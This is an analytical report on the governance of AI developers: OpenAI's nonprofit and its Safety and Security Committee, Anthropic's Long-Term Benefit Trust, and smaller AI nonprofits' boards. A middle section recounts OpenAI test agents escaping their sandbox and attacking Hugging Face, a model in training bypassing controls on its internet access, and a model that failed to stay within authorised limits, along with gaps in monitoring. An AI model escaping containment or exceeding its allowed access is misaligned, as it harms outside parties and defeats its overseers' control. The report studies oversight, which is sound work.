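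Enforcement of the memorandum should also be more regular than charities usually face. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the California Attorney General twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's written consent. If California objects to the boards' make-up, it can now point to a specific promise, whereas before the memorandum an attorney general would have had to argue that the make-up breached a general duty.

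The conditions give the nonprofit less control than it had before, when it controlled the whole business and not just safety and appointments. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the Safety and Security Committee. He added that its value would depend on who sat on the committee, how active they were and what ties they had to OpenAI. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation objected to letting anyone sit on both boards.

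There are signs that the Foundation does not yet act as a separate supervisor. A lawyer for one of OpenAI's operating companies signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. In September 2026 the Foundation still had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain could find no staff assigned to overseeing OpenAI Group. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety". He did not mention the nonprofit's supervisory role, which the attorneys general had worked hardest to preserve. However, he was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark is not a complete account of his views.

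The Foundation's wealth may also affect its judgement. According to a *New York Times* report on its 2025 tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation began that year with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. It will also receive extra shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain fears will make it favour speed over caution. Adding nonprofit-only directors does not remove this incentive, because they too may want more money for the charity's grants. Clause 8 requires them to ignore it in safety decisions, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they do.

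### What a stock market listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for an initial public offering, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks the company will be ready to go public in 2027.

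Listing OpenAI Group on a stock exchange would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would keep its Class N shares. OpenAI Group could probably use the NYSE's exemption from the rule requiring a majority of independent directors, since the Foundation alone appoints its board. Even if it did, clauses 15 and 16 of the California memorandum would still require an independent majority and independent committees. Investors would also get some of the information Not For Private Gain has asked for, since listed companies normally disclose which directors they consider independent, who sits on each committee and which business dealings involve directors.

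On the other hand, new shares could dilute the Foundation's 26% stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove a director. If the stake fell to 15%, removal would require about 78% of the other shareholders' shares instead of 90%. A falling share price would also put daily pressure on directors. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026), Brockman told staff in a memo that revenue would be the most important business measure, and that they should resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission". Group's directors would also have to resist such pressures, while shareholders could see what each delay cost.

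A coalition of California nonprofits asked Bonta in May 2026 to review the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group. Bonta would find it harder to change the memorandum's terms once the public had bought shares in reliance on them.

The Foundation could also give up control voluntarily. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of shares that can vote for directors, and clause 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to surrender the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which gives the attorney general time to hire experts and go to court, but not a veto. With the present boards, nine of the eleven people voting on whether to give up control would also be directors of OpenAI Group.

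## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in practice

Kolter and Christiano, the two nonprofit-only directors, both sit on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). By May 2026 the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. The Hugging Face break-in that July followed weeks of warning signs, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee had heard of them.

### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

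OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. It had just disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people, and the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. The committee initially had four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to judge the safety of products he was responsible for releasing. According to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*, the committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes before presenting its findings to the board.

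As one of the five resulting changes, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight committee of the board in September 2024. Neither Altman nor Taylor received a seat. Kolter became chair, D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone joined.

Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any other change, so it probably has five members. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also vote on OpenAI Group's board. If the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need at least one of those three to vote with them to win.

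### How a release decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's staff first test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, executives then brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and the committee, alongside the full board, can delay a release until OpenAI has resolved the safety concerns. The committee reviewed o1-preview in this way before its launch in 2024. The attorneys general later wrote the committee's powers into their agreements with OpenAI.

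The written procedure is out of date. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI last revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the recapitalisation, so it does not reflect the committee's move to the nonprofit or its power to require safety measures. OpenAI promised an update in August 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes review by the advisory group and oversight by the committee as steps that may happen. Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions must go to the directors.

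The committee also needs enough information to know when to use its power to stop a release. Suppose a model gets around its restrictions in four of 500 tests. The engineers attribute all four to faults in the test software, and executives report a pass in their summary for the committee. The directors could legally stop the release, but nothing in the summary would give them a reason to.

### Two formal delays

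Most of the public evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information or data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

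Kolter's testimony is fairly good evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives submit. He was under oath, although as chair he had a reason to present its work favourably. The requests for information may have had more effect than the two formal delays, because a company that can't launch until the committee finishes its review has a strong reason to answer quickly.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI accepts the committee's authority, or that the delays were too short to do the company much harm. Kolter described delays but no refusals, so there is no public example of the committee stopping a release that management was determined to make. His testimony also concerned releases, while the most serious incident of 2026 happened during internal testing, before any release decision.

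### What staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the usual safeguards because it expected the agents to stay inside a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the outside world. The agents got out, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report in August, which Metz and Stone summarise in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The timeline below combines their account with Not For Private Gain's, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

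| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated began exchanging messages | A team noticed that month but did not understand the significance |
| 26 May | Agents had reached the open internet | An internal team noticed; testing continued |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity continued | Staff responding to it traced it to the test but advised that stopping "was not required" |
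| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Patched it and resumed cyber testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Had not yet identified its own agents as the cause |
| 21 July | | Disclosed that its models were responsible |

Staff had 46 days between the first known escape to the internet and the start of the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI let the evaluation keep running after seeing the problem in late May. The company has since conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

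Hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were. A test agent that reaches the internet through a software fault may look like a routine security bug, of which a large research company fixes many. That excuse is weaker for the decision of 27 June, because by then staff had linked the suspicious activity to a particular test. One employee also admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on these tests.

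It is still unclear why staff thought it was safe to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether staff made a reasonable mistake or chose to keep a valuable test running despite the risk.

### The committee's part in the incident

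OpenAI said in July that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. It has not said whether the committee knew about the escapes beforehand, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose this. The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it included the tests. But the only briefings OpenAI has publicly required of its executives are about major releases, so an agent could escape in May, in a test of a model OpenAI did not intend to release, without prompting a briefing.

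If nobody told the committee, its main problem was a lack of information. More legal power would not have helped, and OpenAI would need a rule about which incidents staff must report to the directors. If executives did tell the committee and it let the tests continue, the directors misjudged the danger or deferred too readily to staff, and OpenAI would need different directors. The committee was also in an awkward position afterwards, since a full investigation should have examined its own oversight. OpenAI did commission a separate outside report from the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood, but it concentrated on how the agents had behaved.

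Courts and politicians may eventually force more disclosure. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 detailed questions in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state Attorney General's Office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that this figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing, so it is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

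The state is suing both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, which supervises the company. The state's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, do not require proof of a breach of the 2025 memorandum. No court has yet ruled on them.

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries. Its complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), says the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies this, saying it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over documents, could produce a fuller account of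 what happened. Discovery could also reach the committee's papers, but a settlement before trial might keep them private.

### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed its own work several times after the attack. In August it paused some training and testing of its most capable models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, until that work met stricter security rules. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed until the training runs complied, however long that took.

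On 20 September a model in training bypassed the controls on its internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

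There is no clear public evidence that the SSC ordered or requested any of these steps. Christiano was on the committee for the September halt and the shelved release, but his membership doesn't show how either decision was made. The committee's role would be most informative in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the directors blocked the model, they stopped a major product while the company was preparing to go public. Management may instead have withdrawn it first, perhaps expecting the committee to object, in which case the committee never had to use its power.

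OpenAI has also built what it calls a Control Room. IT之家 reports that it can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Somebody still has to recognise the danger and give that instruction, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee could do so.

### Time, staff and information

All the committee's members work part-time. OpenAI's 2022 estimate for its outside directors was three hours a week. At that rate, the four members who served before Christiano joined would have had about 100 hours between them for all their board work from 12 May, when the agents' messages began, to the attack on 11 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take about 194 hours to read at ten seconds each. Kolter may well give far more than three hours a week, but directors still could not do this reading themselves. They need people or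 software to find the few messages worth reading.

Not For Private Gain argues that part-time directors especially need such help, but it found no public sign that the committee has any. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI Group must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the contract that sets out this support is not public. Even if the company is generous, an analyst on loan from OpenAI Group who expects to return to a job there has a reason not to embarrass her future managers.

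The Foundation could easily pay for its own staff. It said in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Ten specialists at $500,000 each would cost $5 million, or 0.5% of that, and at $2 million each they would cost 2%. Recruiting people with enough technical skill and getting them access to OpenAI's systems would probably be harder than paying them.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to the group's specific points about the committee's staff, and its general defence concerns the incident itself. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models and that every major AI lab had found the same problem. Both statements may be true, but they do not address whether the directors have the help they need.

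Directors may also learn from staff who contact them directly. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. They denied leaking to the press and said they believed their dealings with outside groups had been within their job mandates. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

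The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI had good grounds. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could reduce what the committee hears, because an engineer who doesn't know which conduct led to them may decide not to contact a director about a worrying test. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would remove some of that uncertainty.

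Outside evaluators could make the committee less dependent on management. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The firms will receive some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The benefit to the SSC depends largely on whether the evaluators can report problems directly to the directors without first clearing them with the executives who granted their access.

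In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He urged outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. OpenAI publishes very little that would let them judge the Safety and Security Committee this way.

### How other developers compare

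Few developers have promised this much board oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found board-level risk committees at three. It scored each company on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. It gave quotations and reasons for each percentage score and weighted the criteria to calculate the totals.

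Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", which takes the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scores 75% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 0% and 50%, their averages are 37.5% and 25%, but the peer ceiling is 62.5%. Across all 65 criteria, the peer ceiling was 54%, so a company could score three times the median by copying what others already promise.

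The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the peer ceiling 75%. Companies can improve there without scientific advances, because banks and airlines already know how to organise risk committees and audits. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. A company could lose marks because its framework leaves out an active board committee, or gain them for a committee that seldom meets. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involved judgement and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The study therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's committee works better than its rivals' arrangements. It does support the complaint about vague wording, since they found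 that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development.

### What internal audit would add

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check whether a company's controls work. They should not run the controls they check. The NYSE requires listed companies to have an internal audit function that reports to the board's audit committee as well as to management, so OpenAI Group would need one if it listed there. The rule does not require auditors to examine the safety of AI models.

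An audit team serving the SSC would need wider terms. The committee would approve the team's yearly plan, control its budget, appoint its head and set that person's pay. The auditors could inspect records and interview staff without asking executives for permission. They would send their findings to the committee and management at the same time, and later check whether anyone had fixed the problems.

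In the spring of 2026, for example, such a team could have compared OpenAI's public statements about monitoring its AI agents with a list of the tests then running. It would have had a good chance of finding that the chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the cyber tests. It could also have sampled security incidents and asked who had decided to let each test continue, and why. The directors would then have known about the monitoring gap before the attack, without relying on the people responsible for the gap to report it.

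The organisation under audit still pays its auditors, who need enough technical skill to challenge its researchers. Auditors also work from samples, and an audit may take months, whereas the agents went from crashing a server to attacking Hugging Face in a week. OpenAI would therefore need a separate rule for urgent cases. It could, for example, require staff to tell Kolter within a day whenever an agent escapes its sandbox, even if they see no need to stop the test.

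## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: outside trustees who choose directors

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), not a nonprofit, and no charity controls it. Like OpenAI, it relies on a separate body to guard its mission. This body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is made up of outside trustees who elect some of the company's directors. None of the trustees sits on Anthropic's board, whereas nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise.

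Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its filings for the listing show that the trust can choose three of the seven directors on its own. The trust also nominates a fourth, but a committee that the founders will probably control must approve the nominee.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced the trust in 2023 as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. They could elect and remove some of the directors at first, and the number they chose would grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, reaching a majority of the board by 2027.

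The trust gets its power from a single Class T share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects the Class T directors; generally nothing else | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | None |
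| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The seven founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary (Class A) shares between them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion. Together they hold roughly 13% of the company through these shares, but their Class F share alone outvotes all other shareholders combined. Public shareholders will have votes, but they can't win if the founders disagree. A columnist complained in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders will have "zero voice".

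### Three directors or four

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. The prospectus qualifies this, saying that the trust "generally" has authority over the Class T directors, who will hold a majority of the seats. An Associated Press report, La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains the difference. The trust elects three directors directly, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

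Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations but exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust has power over its board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. So the trust's power allows a founder to sit on the committee that can reject the trust's fourth choice. OpenAI could not copy this arrangement, because its agreement with California requires an independent nominating committee.

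Suppose the three directors whom the trust chose alone want to dismiss the chief executive, and the founders' three want to keep him. The seventh director decides. If she sides with the founders, the trust can't remove her unless the committee agrees, and replacing its own three directors won't gain it a vote. If the seat is empty, the vote is three to three and the motion fails. Neither side can fill the seat alone, but the founders don't need to, since a tie leaves the chief executive in office.

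### Trustees and their departures

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Because the terms are short, trustees can easily drop a colleague by declining to re-elect her.

The prospectus says the trust's arrangements are meant to minimise the trustees' exposure to Anthropic's financial performance. Coverage of the filing does not seem to mention the trustees' pay. The amount matters because a trustee who depends on her fee has a reason to please the colleagues who vote on her next term.

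Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the four trustees serving in October 2026. At least nine people have served as trustees since 2023.

| Trustee | Joined | Left | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 | Serving | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | By October 2026 | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity |
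| Zachary Robinson | 2023 | By October 2026 | Led Effective Ventures US, a group of charitable projects |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | December 2023 | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organisation |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | April 2024 | AI safety researcher; founder of the Alignment Research Center |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | Serving | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security |
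| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | August 2026 | Former California Supreme Court justice; president of the Carnegie Endowment |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Serving | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Serving | Harvard astrophysicist; member of JASON, which advises the US government |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts between the trust and RAND's policy work. Christiano left to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The next trustee, Fontaine, joined 18 months after Matheny left and 14 months after Christiano did. During those 14 months, the trust had three trustees, though it was designed for five.

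Cuéllar's departure raises a harder question about independence. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment to the trust on 21 January, and by August he was the company's first chief global affairs officer. As with Fidji Simo's move from OpenAI's board to a job under Altman, the answer depends largely on when the job discussions began and whether he stepped back from decisions while they lasted. The rule against financial stakes does not cover prospective employment.

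Cuéllar's departure left the trust with three members again and two empty seats. Stubbs then filled one of the seats, but the other was still empty on 21 October.

Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar all left because of other work. This difficulty is predictable, because governments, research organisations and Anthropic itself also want to employ people who know enough about AI, security and government to serve as trustees.

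### Has the trust reached a majority?

The trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors on time but has been slower to use it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) reads the certificate of incorporation in force in October 2026, a few months before the 2027 limit, as letting the trust elect four of seven directors.

| Director elected by the trust | On the board | Background |
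|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 to May 2026 | Co-founder of the software company Confluent |
| Reed Hastings | From May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix; formerly on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft |
| Chris Liddell | By October 2026 | Former chief financial officer of Microsoft; served in the first Trump White House |
| Vas Narasimhan | By October 2026 | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

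Anthropic did not say who elected Liddell, but loops infers that the trust did, because the seats that shareholders elect were all filled. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

If Liddell and Narasimhan both joined before Kreps left, directors chosen by the trust held four of the seven seats for a while. In early October they held three of six, because the trust had not replaced Kreps after five months. loops presumes Kreps resigned over a conflict of interest.

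The empty seat left the trust's directors without a majority. Under the certificate as it stood in October, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The two Amodeis and Razavi could therefore have outvoted the trust's three directors on ordinary business. Dario Amodei would have had no casting vote on a motion to dismiss him, but a tie would have kept him in his job. The trust could have ended this by appointing one more director. That seat may now be harder to fill, because Anthropic's new certificate requires the committee's consent for the seventh director.

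### Mission expertise and business experience

A nonprofit board needs directors who understand its mission and can supervise a large business, and few people can do both. Anthropic's design divides the work between trustees, who need to understand the mission well enough to judge directors, and the directors they can recruit, such as Hastings, who ran Netflix for more than 25 years. Anthropic says Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry, which is relevant experience for a company that must decide when a risky product is ready.

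None of the four directors whom the trust has elected is a specialist in AI safety. This would matter less if the trustees were, but the trust has changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, described the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. The prospectus now lists four fields: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three. Stubbs uses AI in his research and has written about whether AI-assisted results are reproducible, but that work differs considerably from studying how to control advanced AI. The only trustee known mainly for AI safety research was Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

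In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right for the current trustees, who are well equipped to notice a director with a conflict of interest or a company misleading the government. They would struggle to tell whether a safety test was good, and so would most of the directors they elect. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the committee has nobody with Zico Kolter's technical background.

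### Who can overrule the trustees

The original design let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details and had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If the threshold were 67%, the founders and a few large investors might gather enough votes within a week, while at 95% stockholders could almost never use the power.

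The certificate of October 2026 did not settle the matter. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, and loops found no provision that let shareholders override the trustees. Any such power must therefore be in the unpublished trust agreement. The certificate also referred to an unpublished voting agreement, which could commit the trust to electing particular people. loops asked Anthropic to publish both agreements. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

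The prospectus came out four days later and resolved part of the question. In thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

This gives employees a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in November 2023. A vote has the advantages of being more orderly than a threat of mass resignation and of giving most weight to people who have promised to give their stock away. But the employees still work for the founders, and many will have joined out of admiration for them. If the trustees ever tried to force out Dario Amodei, they would have to persuade employees who might otherwise help him overrule them.

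### What the trustees know and can do

The trust's main power is slow and indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says the trust can't dismiss the chief executive. It can only elect and remove directors, who then decide. Bilanz says the trust can also block important decisions, but the certificate that loops examined gave it the weaker right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If the trustees objected, they would have to act through their directors.

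If the trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic would transfer such a model on Friday, they would have to understand the risk, agree on a position and persuade their directors by then, or replace them with people willing to start that week. Even then they would need a fourth vote. A veto over a short list of actions would be simpler, though it would make the trustees responsible for technical decisions that most of them are not trained to make.

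Anthropic also consults the trust about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safety measures it requires as its models become more capable. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that any change to the policy needs the board's approval after that consultation. The trustees can object to a change but can't vote on it.

Public accounts of the trust describe its powers in much more detail than its staff or its sources of information. Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, and Stubbs is a professor. OpenAI's shared directors at least see the company's board papers, whereas a trustee may know only what Anthropic's executives and directors choose to pass on. The trustees' separation from the company makes them more independent, but it also makes it easier to withhold information from them.

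Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with management would have to go through the effort of removing directors and might not be able to remove a majority. The trust has never publicly removed a director or opposed management, so it is unclear whether it would try.

### Anthropic's replies and the stock market listing

During OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He was probably right that a few outside directors could not suddenly remove Anthropic's chief executive, and the founders' votes make it less likely still. But rules that prevent a rash dismissal also make it harder to remove a chief executive for good reason.

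In its prospectus, Anthropic defends the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and says the provisions for changing the structure preserve flexibility. The company declined to comment to Reuters on the filing, and told the *Los Angeles Times* that regulators' quiet-period rules prevented it from answering. It warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. thezvi thinks the prospectus as a whole plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

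Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He may well mean it, but the trust exists in case he or a successor does not keep the promise.

The money from the listing makes that promise easier to keep for now. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79.4 billion more from the share sale. Together, these are about three times the $69.8 billion in purchases and leases due within a year, so the board could delay a model without immediately having to raise more money from investors. But the company's total commitments are about $895 billion, and it can't pay them without the revenue that new models bring.

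Employees also have more at stake. Those who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but most of the rest is locked up for as long as 180 days. A fight over the chief executive during the lockup could cost them a lot of money. But Gadinis expects a listed Anthropic to disclose more, because investors will keep asking questions and the company will want their trust.

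The balance between founders and trustees should change once most of the founders have left. Their Class F share will then disappear, along with the employees' Class E shares, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will also split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. But Anthropic has not announced a date for the founders to leave, and it may make its most important decisions about advanced AI before they do.

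## Boards of smaller AI nonprofits, and why business experience is scarce

About half the directors of Ai2 and LawZero, two smaller nonprofit AI developers, have business careers behind them. Critics often say that mission-driven AI organisations have too few directors who have run a business, but this describes the two boards poorly. An unnamed venture capitalist made the same complaint about OpenAI's board after it dismissed Altman in 2023, in an article the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The investor said that with Hoffman gone, the remaining directors were "not the business or operating leaders you would want" in charge of so important a company. This was only partly fair, because the board included the chief executive of Quora and a technology entrepreneur.

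### Three nonprofit developers

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014. Ai2 has about 200 staff and is best known for OLMo, a family of openly published language models. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to build an open replica of OpenAI's GPT-3, and it became a nonprofit in 2023.

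The table describes their boards in early March 2026, just before Ai2's chief executive left. A director counts as having business experience if a published biography shows they have run a company, held a senior executive job in one, or invested in companies for a living. Jobs at universities and charities do not count.

| | Ai2 | LawZero | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | At least 7 | 6 | Not named on its website |
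| Insiders | Ali Farhadi, chief executive | Yoshua Bengio, co-president | Unknown |
| Business experience | Farhadi, Bill Hilf (chair), Hope Cochran, Steve Hall; arguably Jody Allen | Maria Eitel (chair), Valérie Pisano, John Rose; arguably Yuval Noah Harari | Unknown |
| Other main fields | University leadership (Ana Mari Cauce); computer science (Ed Lazowska) | Law and policy (Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar); AI research (Bengio) | Unknown |
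| Ties to main funders | Allen and Hilf | None apparent | Unknown |
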